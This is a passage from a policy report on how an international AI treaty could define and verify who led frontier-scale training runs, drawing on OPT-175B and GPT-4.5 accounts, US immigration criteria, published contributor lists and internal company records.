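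OpenAI's staff had more to decide before they trained GPT-4.5, which the company released in 2025. Several of them discussed the run in a video that year. According to *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, Deciphr AI's machine-made notes on the video, work began about a year before training did. The team studied whether improvements found in small models would persist in larger ones. It also carried out several "very large de-risking runs", according to a speaker quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a page of transcript extracts. Whoever interpreted these experiments had a great deal of influence over the final model, even if they had moved to another project before training started.

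The choice of data also depended on experiments. The OPT team (Zhang and colleagues) left out parts of the Pile, a public collection of text, because those parts seemed to make training less stable in tests on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The people who prepared the data therefore needed advice from the people who trained the test models, and it would be hard to say which group chose the mix.

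Teague counts about ten failed attempts to launch the run in the first month. The team later found that a bug in the code that split the model across chips had spoiled some of the early trials. The eleventh run was the first full attempt. Somebody also has to judge which problems can wait until after launch. OpenAI's staff said that they almost always start with unresolved problems, because waiting to fix them all would delay the run unreasonably.

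**Restarts.** Machines kept breaking while OPT-175B was training. Zhang and colleagues report at least 35 manual restarts in two months and estimate more than 70 automatic ones. For a manual restart, engineers paused training, ran tests to find the faulty machines, removed them and resumed from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. This takes skill but mostly follows a procedure, and software can take over much of it. When Meta later trained Llama 3 405B, it recorded 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, about one every three hours, and software handled nearly all of them.

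**Changes during training.** Other problems required more judgement. Engineers track the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, which should fall as training continues. When the loss on OPT-175B shot up instead, the team went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the parameters. They had to pick a checkpoint where the model's internal signals still looked healthy. They also tried a simpler method of updating the parameters, but progress soon stalled and they changed back. Teague reports that Google's engineers handled similar spikes in PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, by restarting from before each spike and skipping some of the training data.

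Sometimes the right decision is to leave a training run alone. A member of the GPT-4.5 team said that things looked really bad but turned out to be fine "probably about half the time". A person who correctly advises colleagues not to intervene may have saved weeks of work, but a list of changes to the run would not include that advice.

**Stopping.** The OPT engineers decided to abandon their eleventh run and move on to a twelfth after monitoring revealed serious problems. They had less choice about when to end the successful run, because they had planned its learning rate over 300 billion tokens. A run can also end without anyone choosing when. At the workshop Teague attended, a developer of Craiyon, a small image generator, said that training had stopped when the team lost access to its chips.

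Teague notes that the OPT-175B team had no formal process for systematic experiments and made most of its decisions through debate. A verifier trying to establish who led the run would therefore not find one person who decided everything.

### Three tests, applied to OPT-175B

An *authority test* covers people who had the title or the power to sign off on the run. It is the easiest to apply, since companies keep organisation charts and approval records. For OPT-175B, it would cover the manager who granted the chips, but it might miss Zhang. Zhang and colleagues credit her alone with the initial planning, and she was one of ten people who trained and monitored the model. *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, Meta's announcement of the model, gives her title as Research Engineer, so a rule limited to directors and vice-presidents would exclude her.

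A *decisions test* covers people who made the technical choices, including those whom colleagues called when something broke. It would clearly cover Zhang, and also any other engineer whose arguments regularly settled what the team did next, but probably not someone who watched the run for a few nights and followed instructions. The test is hard to apply because little of the debate is recorded. The logbook has notes on why the team changed a setting, but a note that "we" lowered the learning rate does not identify who proposed the change or who could have refused it.

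A *necessity test* covers anyone without whom the run would have failed. This seems closest to a treaty's purpose, because a secret project would struggle without such people. But nobody can repeat a frontier-scale run without one person to see whether it fails. *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu, describes the largest training runs as experiments with a sample of one, in which experts judge from the results which parts helped. If a team cannot be sure which technique made a run succeed, it will find it even harder to say whether the run would have failed without a particular colleague.

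The answer also depends on what would have happened without the person. If the engineer who found the bug in OPT-175B's code had been ill, a colleague might have found it the next day, or the team might have used up its three months before anyone did. Perhaps several people on the project were necessary given that limit, but almost nobody would have been if the team had had a year to spare.

| Person | Authority test | Decisions test | Necessity test |
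|---|---|---|---|
| Manager who approved the budget | Yes | No, unless also involved in technical choices | Unlikely, if another manager could have approved it |
| Susan Zhang, research engineer who planned the run | Not by title | Yes | Plausible |
| Engineer who shared the monitoring | No | Depends on how much they decided | Unlikely, if colleagues could cover |
| Engineer who found the bug in the code | No | Not for that alone | Plausible |

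An executive who has not written training code in ten years could pass the authority test for every run at the company. Covering that executive might still be useful, because a government would need managers for a secret project, but it would be a mistake if the rule is meant to track technical ability.

During the GPT-4.5 run, the software kept failing at a low rate, between once in a hundred steps and once in a thousand, and the team had several other problems with apparently different symptoms. Deciphr AI's notes describe a vote on the likely cause in which the correct answer, a fault in a simple summation function in the widely used software library PyTorch, got the fewest votes. An engineer, whom the notes do not name, found the fault by reading through the code and noticing a rarely used path, and fixing it cleared up the other problems too. An authority test would probably miss this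 engineer. A decisions test might as well, since finding a bug is different from deciding what to do about it. Yet finding this one is some evidence of unusual skill, or at least unusual persistence.

### Hundreds of people, or a handful

The GPT-4.5 discussion also shows why a necessity test needs to specify what the person is necessary for. One speaker said the run had taken "hundreds of people", almost all of OpenAI's effort. But the staff thought a handful of people could now retrain GPT-4, the company's 2023 model, because OpenAI had better systems and had learned from its earlier runs.

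If a treaty covered everyone who was necessary when OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, it might include dozens of people or more. The list of people needed to train an equivalent model again could be much shorter, and a verifier worried about a secret project cares more about that list. But the people on such a list need not have led the original run. For example, an engineer who joined OpenAI in 2024 and learned the newer systems could be more useful for retraining GPT-4 than someone who directed the original GPT-4 run and then moved into management.

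The small number also depends on a lot of existing help. The people who retrained GPT-4 would work inside OpenAI, with its code, chips and notes on past failures. In a new laboratory, the same few people would first have to rebuild much of this. The small number is therefore not good evidence that a verifier needs to watch only a handful of people per company.

Large runs also divide leadership between specialists. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said GPT-4.5 needed more computing power than any single cluster could provide, so the team had to train it across several. The team could not have used exactly the same software as for GPT-4. The machine-learning and systems staff worked together on the design for six to nine months before the launch. A definition of a run lead therefore has to cover both machine-learning and systems work.

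Which specialists have the most influence can change from one model to the next. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* attributes GPT-5's lower training compute partly to OpenAI's decision to put more effort into post-training, where extra compute brought better returns. The people directing post-training presumably had more influence over GPT-5 than their counterparts had over GPT-4.5.

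### Shared and successive leads

Many senior people share their posts or leave them partway through. Reuters' *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* (2026) reports that Shazeer, a vice-president of engineering at Google and co-lead of its Gemini models, announced in June 2026 that he was leaving for OpenAI. Less than two years earlier, Google had reportedly paid $2.7 billion to bring him and a team of researchers back from Character.AI, a startup he had headed. According to Huxiu, he was to lead architecture research at OpenAI.

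Shazeer would easily pass a test of authority, but his title as co-lead of Gemini is less informative about particular runs. Gemini is a family of models, and a co-lead might have directed one run closely, approved another from a distance and joined a third after colleagues had settled the design. The title also doesn't show how he and the others divided the decisions. He would still have to count as having led a run after moving to OpenAI, even though his new post is in research and he might never supervise a training run again.

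When people share the lead role, the simplest rule is to give each of them full credit. If two people jointly decided when to restart a run, both know how to make that decision. Dividing the credit would let a company keep everyone below the threshold by appointing four co-leads.

It is harder to decide who led a run when one lead replaces another. Suppose one engineer plans a run for nine months and leaves the week before it starts, and another directs the two months of training. The planner knows how to choose the design, and her successor knows how to keep it going once training starts. A rule that covers only the person in charge on the last day would miss the planner, but one that covers everyone who ever held the post would include a deputy who stood in for a weekend.

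A minimum period would deal with the deputy, but a company could rotate its leads just before they reached it. Adding up each person's time across all qualifying runs would make this tactic less useful. A company may also have legitimate reasons to rotate leads, such as a change in technical plans. Marin, an open project that trained an 8-billion-parameter model, moved to different chips after the first phase, increased the amount of data processed per step by half, and switched to another learning-rate schedule. A different person could reasonably have led each phase, so a treaty would have to specify whether leading one phase is enough.

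### A legal test already in use

US immigration officers already decide whether people held important roles in organisations. The EB-1A category gives permanent residence to people of "extraordinary ability". Applicants without a major international award, such as a Nobel Prize, must meet at least three of ten criteria or provide comparable evidence. One of the ten, as reproduced in *From 8 CFR 204.5*, is that the person "has performed in a leading or critical role" for organisations or establishments with "a distinguished reputation". The O-1A, a temporary visa for people of extraordinary ability, has a similar criterion. IFP, an American think tank, advises researchers that documenting a critical role in distinguished organisations can strengthen their case.

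USCIS's *Extraordinary Ability* (2025), a chapter of the US immigration agency's policy manual, gives officers separate definitions of leading and critical roles. A leading role means the person is or was a leader of the organisation, or of a division or department within it. A title helps to show this if the duties match. A critical role means the person's contribution was "of significant importance to the outcome" of the organisation's or department's activities. This depends on the person's performance rather than their title, so even a supporting role can be critical.

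A treaty could borrow this wording. The leading role resembles the authority test, with the useful requirement that the duties match the title. The critical role is a weaker version of the necessity test. Officers have to decide only whether the person's contribution was important, which colleagues can describe and documents can support, and not whether the organisation would have failed without them. The engineer who found the PyTorch bug would have a good argument for qualifying under this weaker test, but the drawback is that many of the other people who worked on GPT-4.5 would have one too.

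USCIS officers accept detailed letters from people who know the work personally, and applicants need letters from employers to prove experience. But USCIS tells officers that letters should not be the main support for a claim. Other documents should back them up, and officers should consider how the writer is connected to the applicant. A letter that merely repeats the legal definition is weak evidence. Meeting three criteria is not enough to qualify, because the officer then considers all the evidence together and decides whether the person is among the small percentage at the very top of the field.

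When the evidence falls short, the officer can ask for more and should explain what is missing and, if possible, give examples of what would help. The applicant must show that the claim is more likely true than not. An officer who refuses must give specific reasons, and the applicant can appeal to an office that reviews the case afresh. These protections would also be sensible for people subject to a treaty.

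However, the immigration system relies on applicants wanting to qualify. They collect the evidence, and their employers, who usually want to keep them, have reason to write generous letters. If there is too little evidence, the officer can refuse. Many people facing treaty monitoring would prefer not to qualify, and a government planning to cheat would want its best engineers to look unimportant. The employer's letter might then describe a run lead as a junior member of a large team. If the verifier had to prove every case, missing records would help the government cheat by leaving people unmonitored.

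The same engineer might tell immigration officers in 2025 that she had played a critical role in training a frontier model, then tell the verifier in 2028 that she had only helped. Neither statement would be reliable alone, because she had a motive to misstate her role each time. But the earlier one would give the verifier a good reason to ask for more evidence.

### A draft definition

A workable definition could combine authority with actual decisions and leave necessity out, since nobody can test it:

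A run lead is a person who, for a total of at least 30 days during the planning or training of one or more frontier-scale runs, did either of the following:

1. held authority to approve, change or stop a run on technical grounds, and used it; or
2. regularly made technical decisions, alone or in a small group, about the run's design, data, launch, response to problems or end.

When several people share responsibility for a run, each gets full credit for leading it. A job title is evidence of responsibility but is not required. Approving a budget or carrying out other people's instructions is not enough.

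If OPT-175B had been large enough to qualify, this definition would cover Zhang and probably most of the small group that debated the main decisions. It would leave out the manager who only supplied the chips. On GPT-4.5, it would cover people who directed the machine-learning and systems work, but not the engineer who found the bug, unless that person also regularly made decisions.

The 30-day minimum is arbitrary, and the counting method matters as much as the number. If the ten people who trained and monitored OPT-175B had divided its 63 calendar days equally, each would have been on duty for about six days, so counting only days on duty would exclude all of them. It seems more sensible to count the whole period in which someone was responsible for decisions, which would include several of the ten, because a lead remains responsible between shifts.

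"Small group" also needs a limit. Everyone in a team of five can have a real say, but the people who voted on the cause of the GPT-4.5 bug were not all leading the run. A treaty could set a maximum, perhaps ten people for each area of decision, but a company might then avoid the definition by creating a committee of eleven. A safer test would be whether the person's view regularly changed what the team did, though this is harder to prove.

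Negotiators would also have to decide whether to list people in critical roles. Including them would mean fewer people were wrongly left out, but the list could grow from a few leads per run to dozens of engineers. As a compromise, states could declare the ordinary leads themselves, while the verifier nominated people in critical roles individually, with specific evidence and a right of appeal. The draft excludes executives who only sign off on spending, so a state that wanted to monitor the organisers of a secret project as well as its engineers would need a separate rule for them.

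The definition would cover the leads of post-training runs too, provided the treaty gave that stage its own, lower compute threshold.

Finally, the treaty has to specify what happens when the evidence is unclear. It could presume that anyone with a relevant title or a regular place on the on-call rota was a run lead, and let the person or the state rebut this with records from the time. That would reduce the incentive to lose records, but it would also place the burden of proof on some people who had played only a minor role in the run.

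## What contributor lists on technical reports reveal

Companies have already published the names of thousands of people who worked on large AI models. Developers often release a model with a technical report, system card or announcement that includes a *contributor list* naming the authors or credited staff. A verifier could collect these lists without anyone's permission, and the existing ones date from before any treaty gave companies a reason to leave people out. But companies write the lists to share credit, and the lists seldom record who made the decisions.

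### How many people the lists name

Scher and colleagues based their estimate of 5,000 technical staff on six lists, which name 2,708 people in total: 470 for GPT-5, 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, 559 for Llama 3, 199 for DeepSeek-V3, 177 for Alibaba's Qwen3 and 168 for Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

Two of those numbers are now well out of date. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that over 3,000 people, including operations staff, were involved in developing Gemini. *DeepSeek-V4* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) names 318 people. Replacing the old figures for Google and DeepSeek brings the total for the same companies to at least 4,692. That is an increase of nearly three-quarters, but the workforce may have grown by less, because Google may have credited more of the people around the project.

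A single list can produce two different counts. The DeepSeek-V3 report has 199 entries, but Zegart and Johnston, whose study of DeepSeek's authors appears below, counted 197 people because two appear under two headings. Of the 197, 30 worked only on data annotation (labelling examples for the model to learn from) and 17 only on business and compliance, which leaves 150 in research and engineering. The V4 report lists 270 people under research and engineering and no longer has an annotation heading, so some of the increase may come from reclassifying people.

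Smaller developers name far fewer contributors. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 52 for a model from the South Korean company Upstage, and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 43 for one from SK Telecom. *Hy ASR 3.0 Technical Report* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists 63 for a Tencent speech-recognition model, a much narrower system.

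| Report | People named | How the list divides them |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4* | 318 | 270 in research and engineering, 48 in business and compliance |
| Yin and colleagues | 63 | 25 core contributors, including three project leaders, and 38 others |
| Park and colleagues | 52 | 39 core contributors and 13 others, 11 of them from universities |
| Baek and colleagues | 43 | 18 in model engineering, 20 in data engineering, 2 in computing infrastructure, 3 in business and compliance |

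Anthropic and xAI published too little for Scher and colleagues to count their technical contributors. Both have generally issued their model documents under the company's name alone. A verifier that relied on published lists would therefore start with no names from xAI, which trained the first model known to have passed 10^26 FLOP.

### What the different formats show about leadership

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has the most informative contributor list from a leading company, and one of the oldest. It divides credits by area of work and gives titles to the eighteen core contributors to pretraining, who include an execution lead and an uptime and stability lead. Jakub Pachocki was overall lead, Szymon Sidor was vice lead for optimisation, and Amin Tootoonchian was lead for model distribution, systems and networking. A verifier could turn these credits into a provisional list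 of run leads in an afternoon.

But even titles leave room for dispute. *jakub and szymon*, a blog post by OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, praises Pachocki and Sidor and credits both with leading GPT-4's pretraining. A rule limited to the overall lead would cover only Pachocki. The broader draft definition, which includes anyone who regularly made technical decisions, would probably cover both.

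OpenAI has since published much less about roles. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (Agarwal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) lists contributors alphabetically by surname. Pachocki, by then the company's chief scientist, appears without a title between Alex Nichol and Alex Paino. Google's lists changed similarly. *Gemini* (Dyer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) separates core contributors from the rest, whereas *Gemini 2.5* lists its contributors in random order.

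An alphabetical list can include the person in charge, but only someone who already knows the company would notice. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Aagnes, Abdelhamed et al., 2026) lists Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among the other contributors. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) does the same with Junjie Yan, MiniMax's founder. Citing these papers by their first author can also mislead, because that person is listed first only for alphabetical reasons.

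Many Chinese and Korean developers divide people into core contributors and other contributors, but the dividing line varies widely. DeepSeek classed 18 of the 194 people on its R1 report as core, or 9%. Upstage classed 39 of 52 as core, or 75%, and stated that everyone within each group contributed equally. Upstage's chief executive and chief technology officer are both among the other contributors, while *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists Jingren Zhou, the chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud, as a core contributor. *GLM-5* (Ge, Huang and colleagues, 2026) names 48 core contributors in alphabetical order. Being "core" suggests that a person did a lot of work on the model, but a treaty could use the term as a threshold only if it also defined it.

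A few recent reports identify leaders. The Tencent report marks its three project leaders with a dagger. *K2-Horizon* (Han, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a report on a family of open models, groups people by workstream and underlines the leads. Mikhail Yurochkin led the work on both pretraining and mid-training data. These credits are good evidence of responsibility for the data, but choosing data is only one part of leading a run. Some people also appear in more than one group, so the 58 entries in the three data groups cover only 35 people.

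*IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists eight core contributors separately from a six-person leadership and senior advisory committee. An authority test would start with the committee, and a decisions test would start with the core contributors. No name appears in both groups, so the two tests could cover entirely different people.

**Functional groups.** Headings based on function are less explicit, but a very small group can suggest who had major responsibility. SK Telecom's report lists only two people under computing infrastructure. If the company ran its own cluster, at least one of them probably made important decisions about keeping the run going. If a supplier managed the cluster, the most experienced engineers may work for the supplier and not be listed at all. Functional headings also don't show rank. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (Abadji,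 Abdin et al., 2026) lists one founder of the AI company Poolside, Eiso Kant, under research and engineering and the other, Jason Warner, under partnerships and delivery.

DeepSeek puts an asterisk beside the names of people who have left the team, and ten engineers have one in the V4 report. Comparing successive reports narrows down when someone left. Chengda Lu and Guanting Chen have no asterisk in the V4 report, but *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) marks both as departed, so they presumably left between the two reports. This would help a verifier monitor job changes, although an asterisk does not show where anyone went. The people who had left by the time of V4 had also done enough on the model to receive credit, but a list of current employees would leave them out.

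Whatever the format of the contributor list, many reports have only one list for several models. OpenAI's gpt-oss card, for example, covers a model with about 120 billion parameters and another with about 20 billion. Scher and colleagues estimate that the larger one took roughly 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and the smaller one took much less. Someone on the list might have worked only on the smaller model, so being listed does not show that a person worked on a run above a particular compute threshold.

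### DeepSeek's authors as a test case

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, used author lists much as a verifier might. They collected 223 names from five DeepSeek papers published between January 2024 and January 2025. They looked up each person in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research papers and their authors, and used software to trace past affiliations. They found profiles for 211 people and affiliations for 201.

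The study's main question was where China's AI researchers come from. Of the 201 people, 111 had only ever been affiliated with Chinese institutions, and 49 had at some point been affiliated with a US institution, most of them spending only a year in the United States. The study also identified a "Key Team" of 31 people who co-authored all five papers. Their median citation count was 501, compared with 249 for all the DeepSeek authors with profiles.

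The Key Team consists of people who appear on all five papers, so it isn't a reliable list of leaders, although it looks like one. One of the papers, on a coding model, had only 39 authors, 31 of whom made the Key Team. Nobody else could qualify, so even an engineer who kept DeepSeek-V3's training running would be missing if they never worked on the coding model. Appearing on every paper is good evidence of long service and wide involvement, but a junior researcher can have both.

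The study also shows how errors enter this kind of data. Its text identifies four people as core contributors to both the coding model and R1, but its Key Team table marks only one of them as a core contributor to R1. The PDF of the R1 paper and its online entry also name slightly different people. Combining the study's figures for the two versions gives 199 authors, but the study reports 200 in one place and 201 in another. These discrepancies matter little to a study of migration, but they could determine whether foreign officials monitor someone whose name appears in only one version.

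In June 2026 the Hoover Institution released an update to its original study that added two papers, including V4, and applied a stricter rule for inclusion. The number of authors rose to 356. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, so the main finding held. However, the share of authors with known affiliations fell from 90% in the original study to 76% in the update.

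The update also reports a Key Team of 31, now defined as the people on all seven papers. This cannot be exactly the same group as before, because Fuli Luo was in the original Key Team but is not on the V4 list. The other 30 original members are all on that list, three of them marked as departed. Requiring people to appear on additional papers can only shrink the group, so the new inclusion rule or a change in how the researchers matched names must have added at least one person.

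*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (Xiao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) also lists a Fuli Luo, as a core contributor and corresponding author of a model from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi. If this is the same person, two public lists are enough to show that an experienced researcher has moved between developers, though the verifier would still need to confirm the identity.

### Matching names to people

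To match a name to a person, a researcher usually standardises the spelling, finds everyone in a database with that name, and compares their co-authors, employers, subjects and dates. This works well for someone with an unusual name and a long publication record, but badly for a young engineer with a common name whose employer publishes little.

Some results in the DeepSeek study look like mistaken matches. The affiliations that Zegart and Johnston found include Boston Children's Hospital and the drug companies Pfizer, Amgen and Otsuka. OpenAlex may have merged people who share a name, although AI researchers sometimes come from medicine. The study also describes Wenfeng Liang, DeepSeek's founder, as having moved repeatedly between China and the United States. Public accounts of Liang's career mention degrees from Zhejiang University and a hedge fund in Hangzhou, but no such moves. If matching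 can fail for the company's most famous employee, it is probably less reliable for the rest. A verifier that relied on it might monitor a hospital researcher who has never trained a model.

Chinese names are especially difficult because many different names look identical in the Latin alphabet. Ge and colleagues add Chinese characters to one core contributor's name, Shuang Li (李爽), presumably to distinguish that person from another Shuang Li. Other lists don't do this. *DeepSeek-V4* lists "Yao Li" twice under research and engineering. The entries could be two people or an accidental repetition, so deleting duplicates automatically could remove a real person. The report also identifies ten of its engineers only by initials and a surname.

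Companies also list some contributors under names other than their legal ones. *Seed1.8 Model Card* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which describes a model from TikTok's owner ByteDance, says that some of the names on its list are aliases used inside the company. The list also has two people called Di Wu and two called Aoxue Zhang. In the IQuest-Coder report, "X. Ma" in the author list appears as "Xi Lin" at the same position in the contributor list, and one of the credited contributors is "IQuest Coder", the name of the model.

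A persistent identifier for each researcher, such as the ORCID number many academic journals use, would prevent many of these problems. A treaty could instead require the employer to confidentially match each published name to an identity document. Software could not reliably do this from the published name alone.

### Inferring who led the work

When a long list has no titles, a verifier can look for patterns in other publications, starting with papers by small teams, where author order is more likely to mean something. *DeepSeek-V4* cites three papers on model design by DeepSeek teams of 14 to 20 people, none of which lists its authors alphabetically. Liang is last on all three, the position that often goes to the senior person. Three other names appear on all three papers: D. Dai, W. Zeng and Z. Xie.

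This gives the verifier a reason to ask whether those three people shaped the design of DeepSeek's large models. The first two abbreviated names match only Damai Dai and Wangding Zeng in the V4 report's list, but "Z. Xie" could be Zhenda Xie or Ziwei Xie. The method would also miss anyone who made important decisions about hardware or data without writing a paper about model design. One of the three papers describes a technique that DeepSeek was still planning to explore after V4, so having written that paper does not show a role in the V4 run.

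Statistical methods can do something similar on a much larger scale. Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat teams drive scientific innovation*, analysed 89,575 scientists' own reports of what they had contributed to published papers. The activities fell into two broad roles. People in leading roles directed the research and presented it, while those in supporting roles collected data, analysed it or took part in discussions. For each paper, the researchers then calculated a lead ratio:

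lead ratio = people in leading roles ÷ all team members

A team of ten with two leaders has a lead ratio of 0.2. Most papers have no contribution statements, so Xu, Wu and Evans also used publication records to estimate how much each author had contributed to the paper and to science as a whole. These estimates correlated with the lead ratio, which let the researchers estimate the ratio for about 16.4 million other papers. They found that teams with a lower ratio tended to produce less novel work.

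A correlation of this kind is enough for studying teams but not for identifying individuals. If the method mistakes one leader for a supporter and one supporter for a leader, the team's ratio is still right, but a treaty would cover the wrong person. The scientists reported their own roles and may have overstated them. The method also depends on publication records, which are sparse for engineers at secretive companies and for people who joined straight from university. Most scientific papers have a handful of authors, so patterns learned from them may not apply to a list of 300.

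Leads are so rare that a classifier would flag more people wrongly than correctly, as with CSET's classifier of job advertisements. If 10 of the 470 people on the GPT-5 list led a qualifying run, a classifier that correctly labeled 90% of leads and 90% of everyone else would flag nine leads and 46 other people. That would be acceptable for choosing people for a first interview, but bad for deciding whom to monitor for years.

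### Better records of who did what

Academic publishers have tried to make credits more precise. The Contributor Roles Taxonomy, or CRediT, is a standard list of fourteen roles that a journal can print beside each author's name:

- conceptualisation, methodology, software and validation
- formal analysis, investigation, resources and data curation
- writing the original draft, reviewing and editing, and visualisation
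- supervision, project administration and funding acquisition

A person can have several roles and share any of them with others. Authors can also state whether a person's part in a role was leading, equal or supporting.

A CRediT statement for a training run would be much more useful than an alphabetical list. "Methodology (lead)" would suggest that someone made design decisions, while "resources" might describe the manager who provided the chips. But the taxonomy has no obvious place for the engineer who decides to go back to an earlier checkpoint. That work might count as investigation, software or supervision, depending on who fills in the form. AI developers could add roles for launching, changing and stopping a run. The OPT-175B paper took a step in this direction by crediting planning and training separately.

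CRediT also relies on colleagues to agree on an honest account. Journals generally ask the corresponding author to supply the roles and do not investigate them. Two people who both believe they led the work may settle for "equal", and a junior author may not want to challenge the head of the laboratory.

Particle physics handles authorship differently because its author lists are even longer than those in AI. In 2015 ATLAS and CMS, two experiments at CERN, published a joint measurement of the Higgs boson's mass with more than 5,000 authors. In both collaborations, people earn the right to sign papers in general, and neither collaboration tries to work out who contributed to each one.

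ATLAS requires a new member to qualify for authorship over about a year. The person must spend at least half of their research time on the experiment and at least 80 working days on technical tasks, such as maintaining part of the detector or writing shared software. CMS also has a service requirement, measured in months of work. Someone who has qualified can sign papers whose analysis they did not work on, because the results depended on the detector and software that everyone helped to build and run.

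This system is useful to a verifier because everyone listed has done a known minimum of work. If AI companies had a similar rule, a listed contributor would have spent at least 80 days on the model or its infrastructure, and supervisors would have approved the tasks. The list would exclude anyone who had only tested the finished model for an afternoon. But a service requirement does not distinguish the person who ran the project from someone who maintained a small part of it. The physics collaborations appoint coordinators and analysis leaders separately, and the author list does not identify them.

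The incentives would also differ. Young physicists need the papers for their careers, so they have good reason to complete the service and have it counted. An engineer who faced monitoring after 80 days might prefer to stop at 79 to avoid it.

### Undeserved credit and missing names

An *honorary author* is named on a paper without having contributed enough to justify it, such as a department head who only provided funding. A *ghost author* contributed enough to deserve credit but is not named. A personnel rule based on contributor lists can therefore wrongly include honorary authors and wrongly exclude ghost authors.

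The best-known estimates of honorary and ghost authorship come from medicine. *Prevalence of Articles With Honorary Authors and Ghost Authors in Peer-Reviewed Medical Journals* (Flanagin, Carey, Fontanarosa et al., 1998) surveyed corresponding authors whose articles appeared in six journals in 1996 and received 809 replies. It compared the contributions they described with the usual criteria for authorship and found honorary authors on 19% of the articles and ghost authors on 11%.

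Wislar, Flanagin, Fontanarosa and colleagues (2011), in *Honorary and ghost authorship in high impact biomedical journals*, repeated the survey for articles published in 2008. Of the 896 corresponding authors they contacted, 630 replied. About 18% of the articles had honorary authors, 8% had ghost authors, and 21% had at least one of the two. Ghost authorship had fallen more clearly than honorary authorship.

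These surveys may underestimate the problem, since they rely on authors to report questionable practices on their own papers, and those with the most to hide may not have replied. The percentages also don't apply directly to AI. They are shares of articles, not of people, so a rate of 18% does not mean that 18% of the names are undeserved, and medical papers have far fewer authors than frontier model reports. It would be surprising if every list of 300 names were free of both errors, but nobody seems to have measured how common they are in AI reports.

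AI reports contain some hints of honorary credit. Eleven of the thirteen people in the lower group of Park and colleagues are from universities, including New York University and Stanford, and the list does not show whether they gave important technical advice or very little. Chief executives' contributions are also unclear, because some make technical decisions every week and others mainly raise money. An executive's credit could therefore be honorary under a decisions test but proper under an authority test.

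Omitted contributors are harder to identify, but developers sometimes acknowledge them. Xiao and colleagues thank several Xiaomi teams by name, including the data platform team, as well as people "not explicitly listed in this paper". DeepSeek's first large language model report listed 53 people in business, compliance, data annotation and design who were not among its 86 authors. According to Zegart and Johnston, 40 of those 53 became authors of at least one later paper. The company evidently changed its view of who deserved credit, though these people's work may not have changed much.

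A verifier could still use these lists to test a government's declarations. Suppose a state declares eight leads for a run, and the published report names three project leaders, two of whom are not among the eight. The verifier could ask about those two, and the state would have to explain why a project leader had not made technical decisions. Once the verifier knows who a listed person is, the listing is good evidence that they were associated with the project, but it rarely proves that they decided anything. The absence of a name proves even less, and would prove less still if companies began leaving people out because of the treaty.

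## Checking a claimed role against internal records

Published credits can show that someone worked on a model but seldom show what they decided, which the employer's files are more likely to record. Suppose a state declares an engineer as an ordinary member of a training team, but the verifier suspects she led the run. To apply the draft definition of a run lead, the verifier needs evidence of what she approved or decided, and over what period.

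Scher proposes that high-risk organisations keep an auditable record of important activities, such as meeting notes, code changes and computing workloads, and give inspectors parts of it on request. Companies would probably accept this more readily than resident auditors, but the evidence is weaker because the inspected company writes most of the records itself. Scher suggests comparing the records with things outsiders can see, such as product releases.

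### Eight kinds of record

| Record | What it can show | Who holds it | How long it lasts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment and pay files | Employer, title, dates and bonuses | Human resources; tax authorities have pay figures | Years (US employers must keep payroll records for three) | Titles may not match duties, and contractors are on another payroll |
| Organisation charts | Who reported to whom | Human resources | Often only until the next reorganisation | A line manager may make no technical decisions |
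| Project approvals | Who could authorise a run, and did | Management and finance | Usually as long as other financial records | The signer may simply follow a colleague's advice |
| Compute allocations | Which team received chips, and how many | Infrastructure staff or a cloud provider | Varies; bills may outlast internal requests | An administrator may have made the request |
| Job-scheduler logs | Who started a job, when, and on how many chips | The cluster's operator | As long as the operator chooses | Several people may share an account |
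| Code history | Who wrote and approved each change | The company or a hosting service | Usually as long as the project's code | Names can be wrong, and a big decision may change one line |
| On-call rotas | Who was responsible at a given hour | The operations team | Varies; old rotas have little business use | People swap shifts or follow instructions |
| Meeting notes and messages | Who proposed, objected and decided | The participants and the company | Sometimes only weeks, if messages delete automatically | Notes may record only that "we" decided |

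Payroll records are good evidence of dates. If they show that an engineer joined a month after a training run ended, she did not lead it. But they are poor evidence of what she was responsible for, since even a large bonus just after the run might only mean that a rival company had tried to hire her.

Approvals are more direct evidence of authority. Someone with chip manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues, whose verification work is discussed below, that changing an existing chip design normally requires several sign-offs and leaves a paper trail. Training teams can be much less formal. The OPT-175B engineers settled most questions through debate, so a search for signed approvals would find little about those decisions.

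For that kind of team, the verifier has to combine records. Meeting notes might show that "we" lowered the learning rate on 12 May. The rota might show that two people were on duty, and the code history might show that one wrote the change and the other approved it. If the engineer approved most changes of this kind for two months, she probably meets the definition. The number of lines she wrote matters much less. The verifier should also check that the names are right, because common version-control software accepts whatever author name a programmer's computer supplies, and a project's owners can rewrite its history.

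### What a job-scheduler log leaves out

A job scheduler divides a cluster's chips among users' programs, called jobs. *IN2P3 Computing Center 2024 Workload Dataset* (2026) contains records from a scheduler called Slurm that show who submitted each job and when, and when the job started and ended. One user can submit jobs under several accounts. At an AI company, a whole team might share one account, in which case the log wouldn't show which member submitted a job.

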